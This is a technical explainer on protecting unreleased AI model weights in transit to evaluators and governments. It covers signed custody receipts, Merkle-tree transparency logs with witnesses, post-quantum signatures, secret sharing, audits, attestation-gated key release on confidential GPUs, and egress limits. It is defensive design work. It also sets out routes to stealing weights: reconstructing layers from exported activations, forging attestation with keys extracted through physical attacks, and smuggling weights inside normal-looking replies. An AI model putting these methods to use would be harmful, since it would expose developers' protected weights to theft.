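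The custody record needs separate entries for receiving the encrypted files, receiving the key and confirming that the files decrypted correctly. Otherwise, a receipt for encrypted files is easily mistaken for a receipt for usable weights. Suppose the evaluator signed for the encrypted checkpoint at 13:05 on 2 June, plaintext weights appeared online at 14:00, and the evaluator received the key at 15:30. If a summary listed only "checkpoint received, 13:05", the evaluator would be a suspect, even though the leak came from elsewhere unless the evaluator had obtained the key or the weights in some other way.

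## Keeping a custody record that nobody can rewrite

If the developer alone keeps the signed receipts, it controls the evidence about its own handling of the weights. It can delete the latest receipt or rewrite any entry that only its own staff signed, although it can't forge the evaluator's signature, and if it altered the first receipt, the hash in the second would no longer match. In the example, the developer could blame the evaluator for weights that appeared online at 14:00 on 2 June just by changing the recorded time it sent the key from 15:30 to 13:30.

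The post office guards against this by keeping copies of its dispatch forms in several places. An append-only log offers similar protection, but each party needs to keep only a short summary of the whole record.

### Signed summaries and proofs

The best-known append-only logs hold website certificates. Browsers trust a certificate because an authority has signed it, but an authority can sign one for the wrong person by mistake or after a break-in. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162, 2021), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs in which a site's owner can look for certificates it never requested. They note that the method would work for any kind of data.

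In a custody log, the two handoffs in the example might produce seven entries:

| Entry | Date | Event | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 June | Encrypted files received | Evaluator |
| 2 | 2 June | Key sent | Developer |
| 3 | 2 June | Files decrypted and checked | Evaluator |
| 4 | 19 June | Notice of onward transfer | Evaluator |
| 5 | 24 June | Encrypted files received | Government tester |
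| 6 | 24 June | Key sent | Developer |
| 7 | 24 June | Files decrypted and checked | Government tester |

The log's software hashes the entries and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, much as the developer did with the blocks of the checkpoint. If h₁ to h₇ are the hashes of the entries, then

k = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

l = H(H(h₅, h₆), h₇)

root = H(k, l)

On 19 June, when the log had four entries, its root was k. After each addition, the operator signs the new root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed summary is called a tree head.

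The evaluator can ask for proof that entry 1 is still in the log. The operator supplies h₂, H(h₃, h₄) and l, and the evaluator combines them with h₁ and checks whether the result matches the signed root. A log of 10,000 entries needs a tree with 14 levels above the entries, because 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The proof therefore contains at most 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes.

Another proof shows that the log has only grown. If the evaluator kept the tree head from 19 June, the operator needs to supply only l. The evaluator computes H(k, l) and compares it with the new root. If the developer had changed the time in entry 2 after 19 June, the first four entries would give a different value, k′, and the new root would be H(k′, l). To pass the check, the developer would need a value other than l that combines with the old k to give the new root, and nobody knows a feasible way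 to find one. For 10,000 entries, this proof has at most 15 hashes.

Certificate logs can return a signed promise to add an entry within a fixed period instead of adding it immediately, and they can also show tree heads as old as that period. A bad certificate can therefore go without public scrutiny for up to twice the period, or two days if the period is 24 hours. A custody log has few entries and doesn't need to allow this delay. The developer should send the key only after the evaluator's receipt is in the log. Otherwise the evaluator could sign on 2 June and log the receipt a week later, and the log would be evidence only of the later date.

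### Witnesses

The developer could still keep two logs, showing the evaluator one in which it sent the key at 15:30 and investigators one in which it sent the key at 13:30. Every proof from either log would still verify. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this, so users have to trust the log's operator or find a way to compare the tree heads they have seen.

Witnesses can make the comparison for them. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last tree head it saw, checks that each new one extends it, and adds its own signature. Suppose there are n witnesses and everyone ignores a tree head that fewer than q of them have signed. Any two groups of q witnesses have at least 2q − n members in common. An honest witness never signs two conflicting tree heads, so if f witnesses are dishonest, the operator can't get signatures for both versions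 as long as

2q − n > f

With four witnesses and three required signatures, any two groups of three signers share at least two members, so one dishonest witness can't help the operator cheat. The log also keeps working if one witness is offline. With three witnesses and two required signatures, one dishonest witness can let a false version through.

Witnesses see the hashes but not the entries, so they learn only how fast the log is growing. Another evaluator or a university could therefore serve as a witness without learning who has the weights.

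### SCITT and Sigstore

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has extended the idea beyond certificates in a project called SCITT. The June 2026 standard *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a service that takes signed statements about products. The service checks each statement against its rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed proof that the statement is in the log. The standard calls this proof a receipt, although it comes from the log and not from the person who received the goods. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline, so a government tester can use a machine with no network connection.

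The service's rules could prevent some mistakes in custody records. For example, the service could reject the second handoff's receipt if the first receipt's hash is missing or if the first receipt didn't allow a transfer to that organisation. The operator has to log the rules too, so it can't relax them secretly. But the service can check only the parts of a statement that it can read, so the parties lose some of these checks if they encrypt everything.

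Each SCITT statement has only one issuer, so the developer and the evaluator would log separate statements for a handoff, using the same item number. If the developer logs that it sent a key and the evaluator never logs a successful decryption, an auditor can ask what happened.

Sigstore's public log also uses a Merkle tree, but its entries show the hash of each signed file and, usually, the account that signed it. This is useful for models that anyone can download, but for an unreleased model it would publicly reveal which evaluators had signed for something and when.

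### Who should run the log?

| Operator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already knows about its own handoffs, so it learns no new secrets | Can refuse or delay entries that embarrass it |
| Evaluator | Can keep one log for all the developers it works with | Would be a suspect after a leak, and may not exist in ten years |
| Government body | Likely to last, and may have legal powers | May be a recipient itself, and foreign developers may not trust it |
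| Several organisations jointly | None can withhold an entry alone | They have to agree on software, rules and costs |

The Confidential Consortium Framework is software that lets several organisations govern one service running on protected hardware. A June draft from the IETF (2026) defines proofs for logs built on it.

With enough honest witnesses, though, no operator can rewrite the log unnoticed, so the choice of operator matters less. An operator could still refuse entries or shut the log down. Using two logs solves most of this problem, and the SCITT standard lets a signer register the same statement with several services. The developer could run one log and a government body the other, with evaluators among the witnesses. This would probably be cheaper than joint operation, and if the developer refused an evaluator's receipt, the evaluator could record it in the government body's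 log.

### Signatures that outlast their algorithms

An investigator in the 2040s may need to check a receipt from 2026, because spies can go undetected for many years. John Walker spied for nearly 18 years before his arrest. By the 2040s, somebody may have worked out how to compute the evaluator's private key from its public key. They could then use the private key to sign a false receipt dated 2 June 2026.

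Renewed time-stamps protect against this. A time-stamping service signs the hash of a record together with the current time. Before its signature algorithm becomes unsafe, a service with a better one stamps the record and the old stamp together:

T₁ = Sign_A(H(record), 2026)

T₂ = Sign_B(H(record, T₁), 2030)

A timestamp T₁, signed with algorithm A, can be renewed in 2030 by adding a second timestamp, T₂, that covers T₁ and uses a different algorithm. If A fails in 2033, T₂ still shows that T₁ existed in 2030, when nobody could forge it. A renewal in 2034 would be too late, because T₁ could have been forged by then. If the hash function is weakening, the new timestamp has to cover the record itself, hashed with a new function, and not just the old hash.

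One stamp on a tree head covers all 10,000 entries. But a certificate log can't switch algorithms midway, so Laurie and colleagues require the operator to freeze the old log and recommend starting a new one. For a custody record, the new log should begin with the old one's last tree head.

Renewal became urgent in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In the advisory, quoted by the blogger Michael Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies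 see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding the details, but they plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signatures rely on, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because the NSA already preferred other algorithms in its older guidance, which would look much the same without a new attack. A log operator can add time-stamps to old receipts without settling this question, since a few unnecessary time-stamps would do little harm and every month of delay makes the receipts harder to trust if Valsorda is right.

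The main replacement signature scheme is ML-DSA, a US standard based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography that an internal version of its model Claude had produced. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

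A panel of cryptographers explained why the attack doesn't break ML-DSA in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The mathematical problem underlying ML-DSA is built from k blocks of size n. For a fixed k, the attack takes about n^O(log n) steps, which grows far more slowly with n than experts had expected. But ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and raises k for more security. Even against its smallest version, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer and are already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve. It recommends the highest security level an application can support, combinations of schemes based on different mathematics, and systems whose schemes are easy to replace. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum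 standards, and urged organisations to speed up the transition.

Newer signature schemes that haven't become standards are riskier. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could be used to forge signatures in HAWK-256, a version of a NIST candidate scheme, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

A custody record is small enough that each entry could carry two signatures, one from ML-DSA's strongest version (4,627 bytes) and one from SLH-DSA, a standard whose security depends on hash functions (29,792 bytes in one of its strongest versions). A forger would have to break both. The signatures for 10,000 entries would take up about 344 megabytes, far less than one of the checkpoint's 250 weight files.

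### Opening the record on a claim

An append-only log doesn't have to be readable. The parties can publish a commitment to each entry, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. A plain hash wouldn't hide a simple entry, because an outsider could guess the contents and check. With 50 possible givers, 50 possible receivers and 525,600 minutes in a year, there are about 1.3 billion combinations, which a graphics card can hash within seconds. The parties therefore add a secret random number:

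commitment = H(random number, entry)

They encrypt the full entry and the random number and keep copies in several places, since nobody can reconstruct a lost entry from its commitment. They shouldn't publish the encrypted copies. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, and a new time-stamp can't make an exposed entry secret again.

No single organisation should be able to open the entries. A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 splits a key s among several holders. For five holders, of whom any three can recover the key, software picks random numbers a₁ and a₂ and computes

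f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x²

using arithmetic modulo a large prime. The holders receive f(1) to f(5). Any three of these values determine the curve, and therefore s, which is f(0). Two values fit every possible key equally well, so two holders learn nothing by conspiring.

The holders might be the developer, the evaluator, the government tester, an accounting firm and a retired judge. Even if the developer and evaluator both refused, the other three could open the record. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable, at least three will be available about 99% of the time. If all five were required, the record could be opened only 59% of the time.

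Each entry needs its own key, so a claim about one checkpoint doesn't expose the others. To make a checkpoint's entries easy to find, the developer can choose a secret number for it, share the number with each recipient, and have everyone label the entries H(secret, 1), H(secret, 2) and so on. The labels look unrelated to outsiders, but an investigator with the secret can look them up in turn.

When someone makes a claim, three holders combine their shares and the investigator decrypts the entries. The investigator then recomputes each commitment and checks it against the log, so the holders can't pass off a false entry as the original. The holders should also log each time they open an entry, although three dishonest holders could read one without logging it.

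Secrecy is worth this trouble because thieves could learn from a readable record that server EV-07 had a plaintext copy of the June checkpoint until 23 June. Competitors could learn about unreleased models, and foreign intelligence services could see which ones a government was testing for classified work. Even commitments leak some information. Birkholz and colleagues warn that people can analyse such data to work out the order in which organisations built, signed and uploaded products. An operator can disguise busy periods by adding the same number of entries every day, most of them dummies. At 27 a day, the log would have nearly 10,000 entries after a year.

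If the record is opened only after someone makes a claim, it might stay closed for years, because a secret copy gives nobody a reason to make one. Ordinary mistakes would also go unnoticed. By the time anyone asked why an entry was missing, the test lead might have changed jobs and forgotten the details.

### Scheduled reconciliation

An auditor should check the record regularly, whether or not anyone suspects a leak. On a set date, each holder of the weights lists all its copies and the machines they are on. The auditor then opens the relevant entries and compares them with the lists, visiting the machines where possible.

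| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| An entry for a transfer, but no copy at the receiver | A lost drive, or a deletion that nobody logged |
| A copy with no entry | A forgotten backup, or an unreported transfer |
| A copy on a machine the receipt doesn't permit | Someone moved it for convenience |
| A copy past its end date | An overdue deletion |
| A key sent, but no confirmation of decryption | A failed handoff, or a missing entry |

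A monthly check on the 30th would have missed the evaluator's whole period of custody, from 2 to 23 June. The auditor should therefore also check at the end of each holder's custody and make some unannounced visits. With a one in seven chance of a visit each day, the chance of at least one visit in 21 days is 1 − (6/7)²¹, or about 96%.

Reconciliation is much more reliable for detecting carelessness than for detecting theft. Someone who has copied the weights onto a private drive won't list that copy, just as Walker's photographs never appeared in the Navy's inventories.

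*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to look for unreported activity in data centres. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. An inspector repeats some of the work to test the register, then works out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. This works because a chip has only so many hours in a day. Copying a checkpoint uses hardly any chip time, so this accounting would be more likely to catch someone secretly running the model on the evaluator's server than someone copying it.

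Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Walker's case supports this view, since his former wife exposed him. An auditor who is already visiting could speak privately with each member of staff for a few minutes.

Regular checks reduce secrecy, because an auditor who reads every entry learns where all the weights are. The developer can limit this by using different auditors for different models and having them report only mismatches to the other parties. On balance the checks are worth doing, because forgotten copies are fairly common in ordinary offices and a thief can steal one as easily as any other copy.

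### Events that nobody enters

A log with honest witnesses can prove that nobody has changed or removed an entry, but not that each entry was true when someone signed it or that people entered every event. The record for June is therefore still the same whether or not someone made a secret copy. CoSAI's answer to a false claim is to trust its signer less in future, which is reasonable for a software supplier but doesn't help much after the weights have leaked.

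Certificate logs partly solve the problem of missing entries by making unlogged certificates useless. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers to reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. Plaintext weights, however, run equally well whether or not anyone has logged them. If the weights are encrypted, the developer can make them unusable without a log entry by withholding the key until the log confirms that it has the receipt. Every machine that the developer allows to decrypt the weights will then have an entry, but anyone who copies the plaintext from that machine can still leave the copy unlogged.

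## Releasing the decryption key only to approved machines

Once the developer has encrypted the weights, stray copies of the files matter much less, but the developer has to keep track of the keys. Each of the 250 weight files in the example has a 32-byte key, so the keys total 8,000 bytes and would fit on a few printed pages. That makes them easy to steal, much as John Walker was able to photograph the Navy's key lists. If the developer emailed the keys to the test lead, the custody record would list the test lead but not any copies, which was also the problem with the weights.

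The developer should therefore send the keys to a machine whose administrators can't read them. Before it sends the keys to the evaluator's server, EV-07, at 15:30 on 2 June, it needs evidence that the server meets this requirement.

### Protected hardware and signed evidence

An approved machine needs a trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-protected area. For large AI models, this is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the main processor encrypts. Intel and AMD make processors that can do this. The models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's GPUs have their own protected mode. According to the security study *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), that mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

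The weights still have to be in plaintext somewhere because, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains, the model's calculations need direct access to their values. On NVIDIA's hardware, they are in plaintext in the GPU's own memory. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, list what the hardware encrypts: the main processor's memory, the data passing between that processor and the GPU, and, on the newer Blackwell generation, the links between GPUs. The older Hopper generation doesn't encrypt those links. Eight H200s, which are Hopper chips, could hold the trillion-parameter checkpoint, but a developer worried about tampering inside the server should ask for Blackwell.

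Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware about which software it is running. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes its software, and the resulting hash is a measurement. Each chip signs with a private key of its own. The GPU's key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, is fused in during manufacture and never exposed to software. In simplified form, the evidence is

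E = Sign(m, c, p)

where m is the measurement, c is a random challenge that the developer has just issued, and p is a public key that the protected machine has just created. The developer's software makes three checks. The signature must come from a genuine chip whose maker hasn't revoked its key, m must be on a list of approved measurements, and c must be the challenge it sent. It then encrypts the weights' keys with p, so that only the machine holding the matching private key can read them.

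The challenge stops the evaluator from replaying old evidence. Including p in the evidence prevents a relay attack, in which the evaluator connects an ordinary laptop to the developer, passes the challenge to EV-07 and sends EV-07's valid evidence back to get the keys on the laptop. With p included, the laptop receives only a sealed package that EV-07 alone can open.

### From the signed image to the first test

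NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the full sequence of steps for a company that wants to run someone else's model on its own servers. Here, the evaluator takes that company's place. An image is the complete set of software that the virtual machine starts from.

| Step | What happens | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer builds and signs the image, encrypts the weights, and gives a key service the keys and the conditions for releasing them | |
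| 2 | The evaluator sets up the server's firmware and switches on the GPU's protected mode | Unexpected firmware, or protection switched off |
| 3 | The evaluator starts the developer's image | A changed image |
| 4 | A verifier issues a challenge, and the machine collects evidence from the processor, the GPU and the image | An old response |
| 5 | The verifier compares the evidence with the expected values | Any mismatch, or a revoked certificate |
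| 6 | The key service confirms who is asking and what the verifier found | An unknown requester, or a failed check |
| 7 | The key service sends the key through a secure channel | |
| 8 | The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting requests | |

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must fail closed, meaning it releases nothing if any check fails, and must log every release without recording prompts, replies or keys. Those log entries can go directly into the custody record.

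NVIDIA's sequence places the key service on the customer's premises. That suits a company renting a model to a bank it mostly trusts, but the design doesn't protect against a dishonest administrator of the key service. If the evaluator's staff ran the service, the developer would have to trust them with the keys. The developer should therefore run it on its own premises. EV-07 has no network connection, so somebody would have to use a small drive to carry the challenge in, the evidence out and the sealed keys back. This would be tedious but not difficult, because all three are small.

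### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads on protected hardware, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format that identifies a set of weights and states which software and hardware may unlock them. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes it as a developer preview. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains how it works in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

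The builder, who owns the weights, and the custodian, who operates the key service, both sign the manifest. The signed policy lists the approved measurements and the evidence that the hardware must supply. An optional link to an OpenSSF signature ties the policy to the manifest of hashes that already identifies the checkpoint. The key service stores the identity of the manifest it trusts. Otherwise, a requester could submit its own manifest, correctly signed with its own keys, that approved its own software.

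Joint signing is most useful when the builder and the custodian are separate organisations, because then neither can quietly add a program to the approved list. A developer that runs the key service fills both roles, but it can recover some of the benefit by giving the second signing key to a separate team, so that one careless or bribed engineer can't approve new software alone.

Siddique ran a small public demonstration of the release decision. The software created a manifest, signed it with both keys and made two requests, each with a fresh challenge. The first request carried the approved measurement, and the software released the key. The second carried a different measurement, to represent a modified program, and the software refused because that measurement wasn't on the approved list.

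The demonstration tested the decision rule. It ran as one ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and it involved no weights or protected hardware. OPAQUE also supplies 91 test cases in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), covering signatures, release decisions, custody while the model runs, and versions derived from the original. The software passed all of them. However, these tests also use made-up evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs, so they could miss a fault in how the software checks a real GPU's evidence.

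OPAQUE reports separate runs on real equipment, using an NVIDIA H100 GPU and protected Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the exchange works in practice, but they don't show how it would work for a very large model, since a single H100 has less than a tenth of the memory that the one-terabyte checkpoint needs. A developer should repeat the test on the server it intends to approve, with a harmless model and a deliberately altered image.

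### Renewal and withdrawal

Attestation typically happens once, when the machine starts. A machine that passed on 2 June could therefore keep running the model until somebody switched it off, even if the developer no longer wanted it to. To prevent this, WCM requires the machine to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, its software must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

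EV-07 would need 20 daily renewals or two weekly ones between receiving the keys on 2 June and the end of the evaluator's custody on 23 June. Each renewal means another trip with a drive because the server has no network, so the evaluator will prefer weekly renewal. But weekly renewal gives the developer less control, because the machine can keep running for nearly a week if the developer withdraws permission just after a renewal.

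Even an hourly interval is too slow to interrupt a theft, because copying the checkpoint over a fast link takes about 13 minutes. Withdrawal is more useful when tests have ended early or when someone finds a security hole in the approved software. In the second case, the developer can remove the old measurement from the list and approve a repaired version.

Renewal depends on the approved software behaving correctly. The software must have a clock that the evaluator can't slow or stop, and it must erase the plaintext weights from the GPU's memory as well as the key. Siddique warns that a program can record that it has wiped a key without having cleared the memory. The developer should check on the real server that the software clears the memory before sending anything valuable.

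### Fine-tuning and reading activations

Evaluators use an isolated machine to run deep tests, so a protected environment that allows only questions and answers is of little use to them. NVIDIA's published design has this limitation, although the hardware can do more. Its *Scope* covers running a model but not training or fine-tuning.

The think tank Pour Demain has demonstrated activation reading in a protected environment. Tinfoil (2026), the company whose systems Pour Demain used, reports that it ran vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for examining a model's internals. Pour Demain's proposed design lets evaluators record and alter activations, compute how the output depends on the input, and see which parts of the model handle each token. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, fine-tuned two open models on protected hardware.

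Approving software is harder when the evaluator's researchers write some of it, because they change their analysis scripts throughout the day. If the scripts are part of the image, every change produces a new measurement that the developer has to approve. If the researchers load scripts after the machine has started, the evidence doesn't include them. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that attestation normally covers only what the hardware measures at launch. A script with unrestricted access could write the weights to a disk.

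*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes that the approved image contain a fixed interface through which evaluators request particular measurements of the model, while a second component controls what leaves the machine. Evaluators can then change their requests as often as they like without changing the image, but they can't request the weights.

They might still be able to work some of them out. Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a square table of weights W with d rows:

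y = Wx

An evaluator who collects d independent inputs and their outputs, and arranges them as the columns of X and Y, can compute

W = YX⁻¹

For d = 8,192, W contains about 67 million weights, while X and Y together contain about 134 million numbers. An evaluator who must do the calculation outside the machine would therefore need to export roughly two numbers for every weight they recovered. A strict cap on exports makes this impractical for a whole model, provided the interface doesn't let the evaluator do the calculation inside and export a compressed result.

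A fine-tuned checkpoint contains nearly everything of value in the original, so the software must encrypt it before saving it to disk, using a key that stays inside the protected machine.

### The cost in speed

Protection slows a model down because the main processor directs the GPU with a stream of small commands, and each command needs encryption and an extra copy. Calculations inside the GPU still run at full speed. On a Blackwell machine, Verma and Drean found that issuing one command took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. At that rate, issuing the commands for a step with 1,000 of them would take 26 milliseconds instead of 7.4.

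Software for running models normally avoids most of this by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single instruction. The interpretability tools that Tinfoil tested had to send each command individually, which helps explain why Pour Demain measured 33–38% overhead.

For fine-tuning, Verma and Drean compared protected and unprotected runs:

| Model and hardware | What the training changed | Loss of speed | Time for a 10-hour job |
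|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s (Hopper) | Small adapter | 32.3% | 14.8 hours |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s (Hopper) | All weights | 18.0% | 12.2 hours |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s (Blackwell) | Small adapter | 29.7% | 14.2 hours |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s (Blackwell) | All weights | 21.0% | 12.7 hours |

Training only an adapter loses more performance because the GPU has less arithmetic to do between commands. Each figure comes from one run in each mode, so the differences of a few points may not mean much.

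Published figures for ordinary queries vary much more. NVIDIA reports that a large Qwen model lost 1% to 7.5% of its output speed with software that NVIDIA had adapted to protected mode. With unadapted software, Verma and Drean found that a large Kimi model took 118% longer per token when handling one request at a time, and 49% longer with 32 long requests at once. With adapted software, they also measured overheads as low as 1%. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that customers can move any model into protected mode without changing its code. That may be true, but an evaluator who does so with unadapted software could wait twice as long for answers.

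The slowdown also depends on the type of test. An evaluator measuring rare behaviour can request replies in large batches, so the slowdown should be near the low end. A test in which the model works through a long task one step at a time falls at the high end. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, some features of the company's programming tools don't work in protected mode, so evaluators may have to rewrite parts of their software first.

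None of these overheads justifies sending plaintext weights instead. In the worst case for fine-tuning, the evaluator needs about 50% more time, or more hardware.

### Keeping the tests from the developer

The same hardware can also hide an evaluator's test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of closed models requires protecting both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran standard safety tests on the open model Llama 3.1 inside a trusted execution environment, keeping both the model and the test questions confidential.

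Two organisations have since done this with a closed model. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither organisation could see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the replies. The tests ran on Google's own cloud service, so they are good evidence that evaluators can hide questions from a developer, but they didn't require Google to trust anyone else's facility.

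On EV-07, the evaluator controls the building, but the developer wrote the software that reads the questions. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes protection against a malicious image from the model's provider or software that logs what users type. The evaluator should therefore inspect the image before agreeing to it, preferably by building it from the source code and checking that the measurement matches. Attestation then confirms that the machine is running that image and not a later one.

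Disconnecting the network closes most of the remaining routes for leaking test questions to the developer. The image could then hide only a few dozen bytes in each renewal message, enough for a short question but not a set of tests. The evaluator also has to keep or destroy any disk that the image has written to, since returning it could give the developer every question.

Attestation can also give the evaluator hardware-based evidence that it tested the right model, provided the approved software checks the weights against the developer's signed manifest before loading them. Hashes alone couldn't provide this evidence.

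### What an approved program can still do

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. Siddique gives the example of an approved application with an export function, which attestation doesn't remove. If the developer's engineers left in the image a debugging command that saves the model to disk, EV-07 would still pass every check and receive the keys, and anyone at the evaluator who found the command could run it.

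Accidental weaknesses are more likely than forgotten commands. The software that runs a model can depend on thousands of packages, and a crafted prompt might exploit a fault in one of them to read memory. The hardware would still block outside access to the protected area while the program inside leaked the data there. A small image with few features is easier to review, which is another reason to prefer a fixed interface to a general-purpose machine.

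NVIDIA also excludes side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that reveal secret data indirectly.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

NVIDIA's guarantees also exclude physical attacks, and researchers have published such attacks since 2025. In October 2025, a group of university researchers described one called TEE.fail, which works on current Intel and AMD servers. They had physical access to the machines and used equipment that cost less than $1,000.

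Encrypting the main processor's memory no longer kept its contents secret from someone who could tamper with the server. Attestation no longer proved that a machine was protected, because the researchers recovered keys that sign the evidence. These failures also affected NVIDIA's protected mode, which relies on the main processor's protected mode.

Someone with such a signing key can produce evidence containing any measurement and any public key. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key was authorised or an attacker had extracted it from the hardware. The developer's three checks would all succeed, its software would send the weights' decryption keys to an unprotected machine, and the custody record would show an ordinary release to EV-07.

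These attacks require physical access to the hardware. A remote hacker, or an administrator who has only a password, can't carry them out, so the protection is still worth having against the people most likely to try. Chip makers can revoke a signing key once they know someone has stolen it. The developer can also accept evidence only from the chips in EV-07, which makes keys stolen from other servers useless. That restriction doesn't stop an evaluator who opens EV-07 itself.

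The old postal methods work surprisingly well against that, because a server, unlike a file, is in one place, and opening it can leave marks. The developer can put EV-07 in a locked cage with numbered seals, require two people to be present whenever anyone opens it, and inspect the seals at the end. A broken seal would give the developer reason to start looking for the weights, though it wouldn't bring them back.

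### When the recipient is a government

The government tester in the example holds the checkpoint for 98 days, from 24 June to 30 September, on a server in its own building. The developer's inspectors are unlikely to get in to check the seals. If university researchers could defeat the main processor's protection for less than the price of a good laptop, a national intelligence agency with months of undisturbed access probably could too. It may also know of unpublished weaknesses or be able to pressure a chip maker.

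A developer therefore can't rely on this hardware to keep the weights from a state determined to get them. When deciding whether to send encrypted weights to a government, it should assume that government could obtain the plaintext. The hardware would still protect against a single dishonest official with administrator's access and outsiders who broke into the tester's network. Those may be the most important risks for a developer that already trusts the government.

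If the developer doesn't trust the government, it could offer a protected server at a site the developer guards, where officials bring their own questions and take the disks away afterwards. Secrecy rules may forbid officials from taking classified questions there. In that case, the developer has to choose between trusting the government and doing without the classified tests.

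## Detecting a copy and tracing its source

If someone at the evaluator found a way to read the plaintext weights on EV-07 and copied them, the custody record wouldn't show the copy. The developer would have to notice the data leaving or recognise the weights when they turned up elsewhere.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. It suits model weights because they are much larger than anything testers need to send. For example, 100,000 replies of 500 words each come to about 300 megabytes, which takes 40 minutes to send at 1 megabit per second. The one-terabyte checkpoint would take about three months.

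| Speed of the link | Full checkpoint (1 terabyte) | Four-bit copy (half a terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

Anthropic announced preliminary egress limits, which restrict data leaving its network, in May 2025, when it tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4. Its systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had broken into its systems would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed. It had already had to find out how data was leaving its network as part of this work. In the accompanying report, Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

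According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much they would slow its staff down, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. A February 2026 risk report from Anthropic also lists controls that stop anyone writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter.

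A limit on speed still lets a patient thief take a lot. If EV-07 had a 1-megabit-per-second connection, someone could send 224 gigabytes, or 22% of the checkpoint, between the arrival of the keys on 2 June and the end of the evaluator's custody on 23 June. A cap on the total data sent is stricter. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. Text compresses much better than weights, so a developer can set the cap even lower by compressing the replies.

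Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves can compress a model much further than people do in ordinary use if they are willing to retrain it afterwards. The developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy still worth stealing, rather than on the size of its own files.

Slowing a thief down helps only if someone is watching. If the defenders have a chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief gets away with a transfer lasting T days with probability

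(1 − p)ᵀ

If the chance of detection is 5% per day, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds less than 1% of the time. At 0.1%, the rate Brown and colleagues assume, the same thief succeeds 91% of the time.

A thief who controls the server can also hide pieces of the weights in replies that look normal. One defence is to check that the approved model produced each reply. Anthropic has built a prototype that does this on its own production systems.

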